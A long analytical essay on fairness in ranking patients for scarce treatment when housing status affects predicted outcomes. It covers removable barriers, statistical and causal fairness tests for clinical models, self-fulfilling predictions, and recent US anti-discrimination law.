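Eidelson describes another problem that remains even with good data. Among people who would succeed, those from disadvantaged groups tend to look less promising in advance because they have more in common with the people who fail. Choosing the people who look most likely to succeed therefore excludes even more of these disadvantaged people than choosing with knowledge of the results would. If the clinic treats 100 tenants instead of 100 shelter residents, it passes over 60 people who would have survived and treats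 20 who will die anyway.

Housing may also differ from clinical predictors because other institutions judge people by it. An employer or landlord may reject someone for having no permanent address, but rarely for having high blood pressure. Eidelson explains that when employers expect members of a group to lack skills, people in the group have less reason to acquire them, so the expectation can confirm itself. Similarly, if shelter residents learn that clinics turn them away, they may stop asking for referrals and come only when they are very ill, which would make their results worse.

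A model that predicts missed doses is partly predicting what the patient will do. She may have a plan that isn't in the model's data, such as leaving her pills with a sister who lives near the shelter. A clinic that doesn't ask her ignores the person best placed to correct the estimate. She can be wrong about herself, and she has a reason to sound confident when treatment depends on her answer, so the clinic might check that the sister has agreed.

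### Barriers the hospital could remove

The woman's 60% figure assumes that the clinic delivers the treatment in the usual way. If the clinic could easily deliver it another way, her poor prospects result partly from the clinic's own choice. This suggests a separate objection, that a hospital must not refuse a patient because of a barrier it could remove at reasonable cost.

Two invented cases show when the objection applies. In the first, a woman's main problem is that other residents steal her medicine. For $200, the clinic could rent her a locker and have a pharmacy dispense her pills weekly, which would raise her chance of survival from 60% to 78%. In the second, patients must spend three months in a clean room after treatment, with someone beside them at night. The hospital tried paying for lodging and a night nurse, but this cost $30,000 per patient and raised survival only from 60%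 to 63%, because many patients became too isolated to stay.

In the first case, the patient's lack of a safe place to keep the pills is a poor reason to refuse her, because the clinic would be treating its own decision not to rent a locker as a fact about her. In the second, the hospital has tried to remove the barrier and failed, so it can honestly say that the treatment is less likely to save her.

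The objection has to rest on fairness, because the wish to do the most good can't explain this difference. Even with the locker, the woman's chance is 78%, below the tenant's 80%, and he doesn't need the $200. A clinic that cared only about results would give him the place and spend the money on someone else.

The best argument for adapting delivery to poorer patients is that the usual delivery isn't neutral. A clinic that posts letters and hands out a month's pills to keep at home has designed its service for people with an address and somewhere to store medicine. A tenant doesn't need a locker for his pills partly because the clinic designed its service around people like him. Eidelson argues more generally that institutions adapt to the needs of the people who usually occupy them and not to the needs of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that disability should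 influence how and where a hospital delivers a treatment, as well as which treatment it chooses.

The objection also fits a definition in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*. A policy discriminates indirectly if it disadvantages a group without singling it out, and the disadvantages are disproportionate to the benefits for others. Denying shelter residents a chance of survival to save $200 per patient would be disproportionate, but refusing to spend $30,000 per patient on support that hardly works probably would not be.

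We need to say what counts as a "reasonable cost", or hospitals could call any expense unreasonable. Harris sets a very high standard, arguing that resources for saving lives are truly limited only if everything else in the national budget matters more, and that health workers have a prior claim on the money for defence. Harris also argues that people shouldn't lose out because they live where care is more expensive. This is a useful challenge to governments, but a clinic manager can't move money from defence to health care.

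A more practical standard treats logistical problems like medical ones. Suppose a tenant had an allergy that lowered his chance of survival to 60%, and a $200 drug would raise it to 78%. The clinic would almost certainly buy the drug, so it should also be willing to spend $200 on a locker that has the same effect. If it would not spend $30,000 on a drug that raised survival by three percentage points, it need not spend that much on lodging that does the same.

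Finding the woman a home is the job of the housing authorities, and hospitals could object to the spending for that reason, but the clinic can keep her pills safe without housing her. Hospitals could also object that the $200 has to come from some other patient's care. The money for the allergy drug does too, so this is a reason to limit spending, not to exclude this kind of spending altogether.

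A hospital also has an interest in believing that nothing can be done. The dispute about transplant patients without caregivers was partly about who had to produce the evidence. When a barrier is cheap to remove, it seems fairer to put that burden on the hospital, since it knows what a locker costs and the patient may not know that weekly dispensing exists. The hospital should be able to say what help it offered the patient and what happened. It has to offer that help before a scarce treatment becomes available, because it can't arrange lodging on the night a donated organ arrives but could have done so during the months of assessment.

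Removing the barrier doesn't guarantee the woman the place. The two patients' chances, 78% and 80%, are so close that the clinic should probably draw lots. The model would have to estimate her chances with the support in place, and the tenant's chances with any help worth offering him.

### Priority to people who are worse off

So far the woman has been asking for equal treatment, but some philosophers would give her an advantage. They think a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. This would explain why it seems especially bad to refuse someone who is both sick and poor.

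If the clinic multiplies the woman's expected benefit by some weight, she gets the place if the weight exceeds 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. If her chance of survival were 40%, the weight would have to exceed 2, and if it were 5%, the weight would have to exceed 16. A moderate weight can therefore overcome a moderate gap but not a very large one. If treatment would do her no good, no weight would get her the place.

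It is less clear who counts as worse off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether only health should count or other disadvantages too. The tenant and the woman have the same disease at the same stage, so if only their current health counts, neither has priority. If their whole lives count, she probably has priority, but the clinic would have to compare lives in ways doctors aren't trained to. A tenant who is about to lose his flat and has just lost his wife may be worse off than a shelter resident with close friends and a job starting next month.

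*Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources* suggests a middle course, in which a patient's priority rises with both how badly off she is and how much she could benefit. Its measure of need includes youth and poor health over a lifetime. Many people who have been poor for years have also been ill for years, so this measure would often favour them without anyone having to ask about money. It would not help someone who had been healthy until she lost her home last winter, although she may be as frightened and as badly housed as the others.

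Priority for worse-off patients also conflicts with the aim of treating everyone's health as equally important. The tenant could reasonably ask why his survival should count for less because he has a home. One answer is that his survival matters just as much in itself, but he has already had more of what makes a life go well. He might accept that as a reason to pay higher taxes, but not as a reason to be denied treatment he needs to survive.

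### An accurate prediction and a barrier nobody can remove

Suppose the clinic has asked the woman about her circumstances, tried every form of support it can reasonably afford, and still estimates her chance at 60%. There is one place, and both patients will die without it.

The homeless patient can no longer complain that the clinic refused to rent her a locker. She also can't say that it judged her by her address, because it looked at her own situation, although the result is still an average over similar patients. The double jeopardy objection is also weak, because the clinic doesn't value her life less than the tenant's. If an injustice made her homeless, Hellman's argument still counts in her favour, but Hellman says it may decide only close cases.

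The arguments for a fair chance and for priority to the worse off remain, but their strength depends on the size of the gap. They seem strong enough at 78% to rule out automatically preferring the tenant, but too weak at 10% to justify the deaths a coin toss would cause. At 60%, a hospital could defend either treating the tenant or holding a lottery with somewhat lower odds for the other patient, as long as it chose the rule before it knew the patients and applied it to everyone.

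If the clinic treats the tenant instead of the patient in the shelter, its decision may be right but still partly unfair. In Broome's theory, a large benefit can outweigh fairness, but the patient who goes without treatment still has an unmet claim to it. The clinic would owe her any other care that could help. She would also have a complaint against the authorities that left her in a shelter, because a government may be able to remove a barrier that a clinic can't.

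## Testing a model for fairness, and removing the variables

A hospital that uses a model to rank patients can compare how the model treats housed and unhoused patients, or it can delete housing from the data. Statisticians have studied both approaches, mostly with race as the disputed variable. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) cites a textbook that lists nineteen criteria for a fair algorithm, and some of the best-known criteria conflict.

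### Three tests that conflict

Three tests are especially common. They compare groups of patients, such as tenants and shelter residents.

- Calibration within groups: P(success | score = s, group) = s. Of the shelter residents with a score of 60%, about 60% succeed, and the same is true of tenants.
- Equal true-positive rates: P(selected | would succeed if treated, group) is the same for every group. Tenants and shelter residents who would succeed are equally likely to get a place.
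- Equal selection rates: P(selected | group) is the same for every group, whatever the patients' prospects.

Suppose that 100 tenants and 100 shelter residents want a treatment and the clinic has 120 places. Patients who have a phone and a safe place for their medicine have a 90% chance of success, and the others have a 40% chance. Eighty tenants and 40 shelter residents have both, so the average chance is 80% for tenants and 60% for shelter residents. The model predicts every patient's chance correctly, so it is calibrated in both groups.

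The table shows three ways to fill the places. Within each group, the clinic always takes the patients with the highest scores first.

| Rule | Tenants treated | Shelter residents treated | True-positive rate, tenants | True-positive rate, shelter residents | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores overall | 80 | 40 | 90% | 60% | 108 |
| Equal selection rates | 60 | 60 | 68% | 73% | 98 |
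| Equal true-positive rates | 63 | 57 | 71% | 71% | about 100 |

To equalise either rate, the clinic has to treat some shelter residents with a 40% chance ahead of tenants with a 90% chance. The conflict comes from a simple identity:

share selected × success rate among those selected = success rate of the whole group × true-positive rate

Each side is the share of the group that gets a place and succeeds. If the two groups have the same selection rate and the same true-positive rate, the success rates of selected tenants and selected shelter residents must be in the ratio 80 to 60. A clinic that applies one cut-off to calibrated scores will rarely produce that ratio. A lottery produces it, but only 84 patients would succeed.

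*Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (He and Guo, 2020) describes a related result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Except in rare cases, a calibrated algorithm can't also give similar predictions to people in different groups who go on to have the same outcome. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can equalise one type of error between groups, but that the result is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. In the clinic, that would make scores less accurate for some tenants without improving them for anyone in the shelter.

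Coots, Linn and colleagues object in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that equalising rates can harm the groups that reformers want to protect. In data from a lung cancer screening trial, 74% of Black patients, 62% of White patients, 36% of Hispanic patients and 35% of Asian patients had a risk above the recommended 2% cut-off. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.6% for Black patients and lower it to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients. Some Black patients would then miss a scan they could expect to benefit from, while some Asian and Hispanic patients would have a scan likely to do more harm than good.

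This objection is strong for screening, where the cut-off is the point where benefit and harm are equal. In the clinic with 120 places, the cut-off is only the point where the places run out. A shelter resident with a 40% chance may still gain a great deal from treatment, so lowering the cut-off for her group harms the tenant who loses a place rather than her.

### When a correct score reflects a missing locker

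*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that calibration, though generally desirable, provides little guarantee of equitable decisions. The clinic's model, for example, scores every shelter resident correctly, yet ranking by those scores gives places to 40% of shelter residents and 80% of tenants. The difference is due entirely to phones and storage.

Suppose the clinic lent a phone and a locker to every selected patient who lacked them, and this raised their chance of success to 90%. The clinic could then draw lots for the 120 places and, on average, pass all three tests. It would still expect 108 successes, the same number as when it took the highest scores, because it already had 120 candidates with a 90% chance. But shelter residents would now have an equal chance of getting a place, and the only added cost would be the phones and lockers.

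Calibration is a basic test, but it is still worth checking because a model can fail it for poor patients. Chakradeo and colleagues report that SCORE2, a heart-risk score used in Europe, performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status in the Netherlands.

A hospital might instead try to equalise health outcomes. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proved that treating groups at equal rates usually conflicts with equal outcomes. Equal rates and equal outcomes are possible together only if the group that does worse untreated also gains more from treatment, by exactly enough to close the gap. In the earlier example with 100 courses, unhoused patients start 30 percentage points behind and gain 5 points more from treatment than housed patients. Equal rates can't close that gap, because the clinic would have to treat 600% of the patients in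 each group.

Jo and colleagues assume that policymakers can't make the treatment itself more effective. If support raised the success rate of treated unhoused patients to 70%, as in the earlier example, the clinic could give 83 courses to unhoused patients and 17 to housed patients. About 63% of each group would then do well.

### Which paths from housing may count

Statistical tests show that two groups fare differently, but not why. Causal tests start from a diagram of how one thing affects another. Housing could affect the outcome of treatment along at least three paths:

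- housing → storage → doses taken → outcome
- housing → attendance → outcome
- housing → severity of illness → outcome

A hospital might judge it acceptable to consider severity, because sicker patients respond less well, but unacceptable to hold trouble storing medicine or attending appointments against a patient. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect that reaches the outcome along paths that people have judged unacceptable.

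Suppose the woman in the shelter has a 60% chance of success and the tenant has an 80% chance, and that 8 points of the gap come from storage, 7 from attendance and 5 from her more severe illness. Her adjusted score is the chance she would have with the same illness but the storage and attendance she would have had in a flat. If the effects simply add up, it is 60 + 8 + 7 = 75%. The tenant still ranks higher, but only because the woman's illness is more severe.

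Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give the general condition for decisions, called path-specific fairness. In slightly simplified notation, it is

E[D(Π, h′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is the decision, 1 for treatment and 0 for refusal. Π is the set of forbidden paths, h′ is the other housing status, and W is the set of facts used to group similar patients. The condition holds if changing a patient's housing status along the forbidden paths alone would leave the average decision unchanged.

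A locker changes where a patient keeps her medicine without changing where she sleeps. This makes it less odd to imagine a patient whose illness is affected by living in a shelter but who can store her medicine as if she lived in a flat. Nabi and Shpitser compare this kind of split to a nicotine patch, which separates the effects of nicotine from those of smoke. Researchers have also used path-specific methods to estimate the role of adherence when HIV treatment fails.

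#### Who decides, and with what data

No dataset can show which causal paths are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser say the answer depends on the domain, and give the example of a fitness test, which may be a fair requirement for a builder but not for an accountant. Mhasawade and Chunara (2020), in *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, suggest that policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists discuss the question together. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) also mentions clinicians and patient groups, who are more likely to know that a patient may have missed a visit because they lost their phone.

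The hospital needs records of storage, attendance and severity, which many hospitals lack. It also needs records of anything that affects both housing and the outcome, or both attendance and the outcome. If drug use causes some patients to lose their homes and also to miss doses, a model without data on drug use will overestimate the effect of housing. When the data can't identify the effect, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure than apply a correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

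The diagram may be wrong. Software can infer one from data, and *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares the diagrams such software infers from heart failure data with one based on experts' knowledge. A diagram can also leave out the neighbourhood. Mhasawade and Chunara cite evidence that patients from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to return to hospital after sepsis than other patients with the same individual risk factors. A hospital that corrected only for individual circumstances would miss this difference.

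#### An adjusted score is not a forecast

The woman's 75% is the chance she would have with a tenant's storage and attendance. If the clinic gives her the place but no locker, her chance is still 60%. The adjusted score can be a reason to treat her, but staff who read it as a forecast would expect too much. If the clinic removes both barriers, 75% becomes an estimate of her actual chance.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) makes the related criticism that path-specific methods treat social conditions as fixed features of people rather than things a policy could change. This describes common practice accurately, but a clinic can also use the same diagram to find where to intervene. In the example, a locker would be worth up to 8 points and help with attendance up to 7.

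Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more general objection. They prove that causal fairness constraints almost always lead to a policy that is worse by every relevant standard than some unconstrained policy. In their example of college admissions, the constraints produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had without them. Under one prominent definition, the college has to admit every applicant with the same probability.

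The clinic with 120 places shows how this happens. One of the constraints requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, the latter meaning that patients who would fail are equally likely to get a place in either group. To meet both requirements and fill every place, the clinic would have to treat about one tenant with a 40% chance of success while turning away about 17 tenants with a 90% chance. Replacing that tenant with one of the 17 would do more good without taking a place from anyone in the shelter.

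The loss in this example is only half of one successful treatment, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be in other cases. It also compares policies only by their results. A patient who thinks it wrong to lose a place because they have no locker may still object, even if another rule would produce better totals. But if the hospital's aim is to treat more unhoused patients successfully, it would do better to pursue that aim directly.

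### Deleting housing from the model

Removing housing looks simpler than any of these tests. In the earlier case with worse barriers, there are 100 courses for 100 housed and 100 unhoused patients. Treatment raises the share who do well from 60% to 80% among housed patients and from 30% to 45% among unhoused patients. If the model has no information that distinguishes the two groups, the clinic will on average treat half of each:

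- housed: 50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.60 = 70 do well
- unhoused: 50 × 0.45 + 50 × 0.30 = 37.5 do well

The total is 107.5 good outcomes, compared with 110 under gain ranking, which gives every course to housed patients. Removing housing from the model therefore produces 2.5 fewer good outcomes overall, with 10 fewer among housed patients and 7.5 more among unhoused patients. A clinic would prefer the model without housing if it gave a good outcome for an unhoused patient at least a third more weight than one for a housed patient.

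Removing housing from the model can even increase the number of good outcomes if the hospital had been ranking patients by their chance of success instead of by how much they gain from treatment. In the original version of the example, where 55% of treated unhoused patients do well, ranking by success produces 110 good outcomes, a model without housing produces 112.5, and ranking by gain produces 115.

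#### Missed visits, postcode and insurance

Real records contain other information about housing. Suppose that 60 of the 100 unhoused patients and 20 of the 100 housed patients have missed visits, and that missed visits are otherwise unrelated to how much a patient will gain. In the case with worse barriers, a model without housing data would estimate an average gain of about 18 points for patients with no missed visits and 16 for those with missed visits. The clinic would offer its 100 courses to the 120 patients with no missed visits. About 67 would go to housed patients and 33 to unhoused ones, for a total of 108.3.

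Removing the housing variable therefore protects unhoused patients only partly. It also denies treatment to the 20 housed patients with missed visits, who would benefit as much as any other housed patient. If postcode and type of insurance together identified every unhoused patient, the clinic would again treat only housed patients.

*Addressing Fairness, Bias and Class Imbalance in Machine Learning* (2021) describes this weakness of removing variables in general terms, and adds that a protected characteristic or its proxies may even be essential for training a fair model. Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because some also contain medical information. Missed visits, for example, can be a sign of illness or of side effects that keep a patient at home.

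A better option is to replace a crude variable with a measurement of what it stood for. Coots and colleagues describe such a change in equations that estimate kidney function from a blood test. Older equations included race. Some hospitals responded by reporting the "White/other" result for everyone, which probably made Black patients look sicker than they were. Researchers later replaced race with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and the new estimates were approximately calibrated for both groups. The clinic could similarly replace "lives in a shelter" with answers about storage, phones and transport. A patient who lacked these would still get a lower score, but the clinic would know what to offer her.

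Removing a variable can also improve a model's result on a fairness test without improving the average expected outcome for patients. Anderson and colleagues compared the 2018 version of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in small children, with the 2022 version, which dropped race. True-positive rates for Black and other children were significantly closer in the 2022 version. Recommendations for a catheter changed for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. But the average expected value of the outcomes, on a scale based mainly on costs, was 0.950 for both versions, and the gap in this value between the groups did not change significantly.

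### The case for keeping the information

Manski and colleagues argue that discarding a variable that helps predict illness can never raise patients' expected health and will often lower it. They wrote about race, but their proof applies to any variable.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have generous insurance. A newer insulin works well for 90% of them, but for only 50% of the other patients, who often can't afford it. An older insulin works well for 80% of the well-insured patients and 75% of the others. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's insurance does best by prescribing the older drug, which works well for 77.5% on average. A doctor who does know can give the newer drug to the well-insured patients and the older one to the rest, and the average rises to 82.5%. In general, if A and B are the expected results of two treatments for patients with characteristic z, then

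E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

The left side is the average result when the doctor picks the better treatment for each type of patient. The right side is the result of picking one treatment for everybody.

In an example adapted from Manski and colleagues, a man with type 1 diabetes and little money has insurance that won't cover the newest insulin. His doctor prescribes an older type because he can afford it and is more likely to keep taking it. Information about his poverty helps him because it changes which treatment he gets, not whether he gets one.

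#### Scarcity changes who gains

The proof applies when each patient can have the treatment that is best for her. Manski and colleagues also assume that one patient's care doesn't affect anyone else, and conclude that patients of all races are better off when doctors use the information. The conclusion fails when there are only 100 courses of treatment for 200 patients. Using information about housing then leads to 2.5 more good outcomes in total, but 7.5 fewer among unhoused patients. Anyone who defends using housing in such cases has to argue that the larger total justifies the loss to unhoused patients.

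The gain from an extra variable may also be small. Coots and colleagues compared two models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly calibrated, but 94% of people would get the same screening advice from either model. Adding race increased the estimated benefit of screening by only 0.2%, because the people whose advice changed were close to the cut-off and had little to gain or lose from a test. This reasoning doesn't apply to scarce treatments, because a patient who just misses getting the last available liver may die.

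#### Conditions for the argument

Even where the aim is to do the most good, the argument holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the model's target is the outcome that matters. Manski and colleagues state this condition and set aside cases like the American algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. A target that seems sensible can have the same flaw. Coots and colleagues discuss a model that ranks people for lung screening by the years of life they would gain. Black Americans live shorter lives on average, partly because of differences in income, so the model may predict that people will benefit less from a scan because they are poor.

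The model must also estimate gain rather than success, because the proof compares each patient's results under different treatments. More accurate predictions of success can make an allocation worse, as they did in the original example with 100 courses.

Finally, the argument assumes that the level of support is fixed. Manski and colleagues extend their model to two periods, with efforts to prevent disadvantage in the first and treatment in the second, so the patient's circumstances are fixed by the time the doctor chooses a treatment. A locker doesn't fit this division, because the clinic can provide it along with the treatment. But "drug plus locker" could be another treatment option in their model, and the argument would then be a reason to ask patients about storage, since the clinic can't otherwise tell who needs the locker.

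Hospitals that want to help unhoused patients have a similar reason to keep the data. Jo and colleagues proved that for any allocation policy that ignores group membership, there is a policy that uses it and produces gaps in outcomes that are no larger, and sometimes smaller. In simulated data, He and Guo found that giving preference to a protected group could greatly increase the total benefit when policymakers allowed only a small gap in outcomes. A hospital could therefore leave housing out of the ranking but keep it in the records, and use it to offer help and to check which patients the ranking passes over.

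### Predictions that confirm themselves

All of these tests require data on how patients would do if treated. As with transplants, a hospital observes these outcomes only for the patients it treats, which computer scientists call the "selective labels" problem. In the clinic with 120 places, 24 of the 60 shelter residents with low scores would have succeeded, but the clinic turned all 60 away. Its records don't include those 24 missed successes, so it can't calculate its true-positive rate.

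Staff can also wrongly conclude from the records that a refusal was right. Suppose a clinic has enough medicine for everyone, and 80% of housed patients and 45% of unhoused patients do well with treatment. The clinic then stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of doing well is below 50%. The unhoused patients now go untreated, and only 30% of them do well. Staff who review the results will see that patients with low scores did badly, as the model predicted.

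If there are 100 patients in each group, the C statistic, the usual measure of accuracy, rises from 0.69 to 0.75 because the two groups' results are now further apart. The model appears more accurate, although 15 more patients did badly.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. In their setting, a hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose score is above a cut-off. The score depends on one yes-or-no feature, such as housing. If a high score means a good outcome and the treatment helps both groups, the C statistic will stay the same or rise. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the change also harms the patients it now refuses. None of this depends on how accurate the model was before the hospital adopted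 it.

In their example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients with advanced cancer who are expected to survive longest, and these patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes the model look more accurate.

A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose a clinic treats nobody, and 60% of housed patients and 30% of unhoused patients do well. It then starts treating only the unhoused patients, because they are at greater risk, and 45% of them do well. The C statistic falls from 0.65 to 0.58, although 15 more of every 100 unhoused patients do well. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it.

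Calibration is more informative, but staff can easily misread it. In the clinic that stopped treating unhoused patients, the model predicted success for 45% of them and only 30% did well. The difference is the harm done by refusing treatment, but staff might conclude that the model had been too optimistic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that if a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it this way, its use has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where the change makes no difference to outcomes.

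Retraining on the new results makes the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and they die. A model trained on the new records then predicts a survival rate of 0%. By then ECMO may have improved enough to save some patients like these, but the hospital would have no way of finding out.

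Sometimes denying a patient treatment doesn't change the outcome, because the patient would have died even with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts some such cases as self-fulfilling too, and argues that they also prevent doctors from learning. Doctors can't tell which patients treatment would have saved, because those patients die untreated along with the ones it wouldn't have saved.

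### Trials and lotteries near the cut-off

van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best way to find out whether a model helps. Some doctors or hospitals, chosen at random, use the model while others don't, and researchers compare how all their patients fare. Such trials are expensive, however, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that they can take so long that the model is out of date when the results arrive. To be useful here, a trial would also have to report results for unhoused patients separately, since a benefit to housed patients could hide a loss to the others.

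Researchers can also build models that estimate each patient's outcome with and without treatment, which is what gain ranking requires. These models work best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they can overestimate how well untreated patients will do if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, as may have happened with the early HIV drugs.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Both steps would limit the damage from retraining. But if a hospital has refused nearly all unhoused patients for years, there will be little data on treated patients to learn from.

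A hospital with scarce places could get better evidence by randomising near the cut-off. With 100 places a month, it could give 90 to the patients at the top of its list and draw lots for the other 10 among the next 40 patients. After a year it could compare 120 treated patients with 360 similar untreated ones. If 45% of the treated patients and 30% of the untreated ones did well, the estimated gain from treatment would be 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Little benefit would be lost if patients near the cut-off have similar prospects, and those just below it would get a chance of treatment that they would not have under a strict ranking.

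The lottery would not show how patients far below the cut-off do with treatment, and a model that underestimates unhoused patients' chances may have put most of them there. The hospital could reserve a few places for a lottery among these lower-ranked patients, though it would expect fewer of them to do well than patients near the cut-off. This would show only how they do when treatment is delivered in the usual way. To find out how much a locker or a visiting nurse improves their chances, the hospital would have to assign those at random too.

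## What the law allows

A hospital that refused to treat the woman in the shelter because she had no home would often not be violating discrimination law. Most discrimination laws protect only the characteristics they list, which usually don't include income or housing. She would have to show that the refusal was connected to a listed characteristic, such as her race or a disability.

Suppose a Black woman with schizophrenia lost her flat during a long stay in a psychiatric ward, and now needs a six-month outpatient treatment that isn't scarce. The hospital scores each patient from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to finish the treatment, and refuses anyone below 50. She scores 45, but would have scored 60 if she rented a flat. In the past year, the hospital has refused 40 of 200 Black patients (20%) and 80 of 800 white patients (10%). It could have kept her medicine at its pharmacy and sent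 a nurse to her shelter for about $200 a patient, but it didn't offer this.

### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every American hospital. One of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". The online text of the regulations, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as automated or non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, so the term includes paper checklists as well as machine-learning models.

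The regulation prohibits hospitals from discriminating through such tools. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with an input that measures a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The last two duties have applied since 1 May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider Section 1557 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register.

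Hospitals' duty to find and check tools would not cover a score based only on housing and missed appointments. In the May 2024 rule, published on govinfo, the US health department (HHS) said it did not require hospitals to find every tool that uses an indirect measure of race or disability because so many variables can serve as one. HHS advised caution with tools known to use these measures and noted that using them to discriminate is still illegal.

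Few scores use housing alone, however. Many include age, which is a protected characteristic. The Barcelona score for HIV patients also includes severe mental illness, which is often a disability, and language barriers, which can be linked to national origin. An American hospital that used it would have to reduce the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use". That wording covers the whole tool, so the hospital would arguably have to examine the points given for housing too.

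The woman might never learn that a score was involved. HHS called disclosure good practice but declined to require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use. Hospitals may also know little about the tools they buy. A separate 2024 rule required makers of certified record software to share some information about decision tools. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published in October, removes or revises some certification requirements and covers decision support. A hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the contract.

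The tools regulation also excludes patient scheduling that is unrelated to clinical decisions. Much overbooking software therefore probably falls outside it, though Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies.

### Race after the changes of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, refusal rates of 20% and 10% could have caused the hospital legal trouble even if nobody meant to discriminate. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the regulations under it also covered policies with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. JD Supra's *The Department of Justice’s Final Rule Eliminates Liability for Disparate Impact Discrimination* explains that if a college's policy harmed one racial group more than others, the college had to justify it as necessary and show that no less discriminatory alternative was available.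 The hospital would have struggled to show that it had no such alternative, because it could have stored the medicine and sent a nurse.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations in December. The federal employment agency had already told its investigators to close pending disparate-impact cases, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from the Title VI regulations that apply to hospitals, with immediate effect, arguing that the old provisions went beyond the statute and gave institutions a reason to balance their numbers by race.

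Under Title VI, HHS will now ask whether the hospital intended to discriminate, though it will still consider statistical disparities along with other evidence. Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s allow courts to infer intent from evidence such as a policy's history and departures from normal procedure, but not merely from managers' knowledge that the policy would affect one race more. If the hospital added housing to its score only to make better predictions, the woman would probably lose. Whether the hospital had a cheap alternative would no longer be a separate test, although ignoring one might count as weak evidence of intent.

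The change matters mainly because only the government could enforce the disparate impact provisions. Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

The effect on Section 1557 is less clear. LeadingAge notes that HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights* argues that Section 1557 also adopted a disparate-impact approach. But the Section 1557 rule's specific prohibitions on racial discrimination come from the regulations that HHS has just cut. A claim based only on unequal racial effects now looks doubtful, and the current HHS seems unlikely to pursue one.

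HHS also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. This makes some of the remedies researchers have proposed riskier. For example, the most successful fix for overbooking told the software to minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest, and a patient from another group might now complain of intentional discrimination. A similar rule for patients without stable housing would be safer, because these laws don't protect housing status. Hospitals can therefore give homeless patients extra help, but they can also count homelessness against them.

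### When homelessness and disability overlap

The woman's schizophrenia gives her a better claim. Section 1557 and the older Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act protect people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Schizophrenia, HIV and insulin-dependent diabetes usually qualify, but homelessness alone does not.

Hospitals must make reasonable modifications to their practices when needed to avoid disability discrimination, unless a modification would fundamentally alter the programme. A disabled patient qualifies for treatment if she could meet the essential requirements with reasonable modifications, or if the hospital removed a transport barrier. Her score of 45 is a forecast for the treatment as the hospital usually delivers it, so it doesn't settle whether she qualifies. These rules reflect the moral argument about removable barriers, but they cover only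 disabled patients.

HHS's 2024 explanation gives an example similar to hers. A hospital's triage flowchart for emergencies such as a pandemic may discriminate if it screens out disabled people based on their expected response to treatment, without assessing them individually or allowing for the effects of their disability. HHS enforcement led six states to revise their triage standards during the Covid pandemic.

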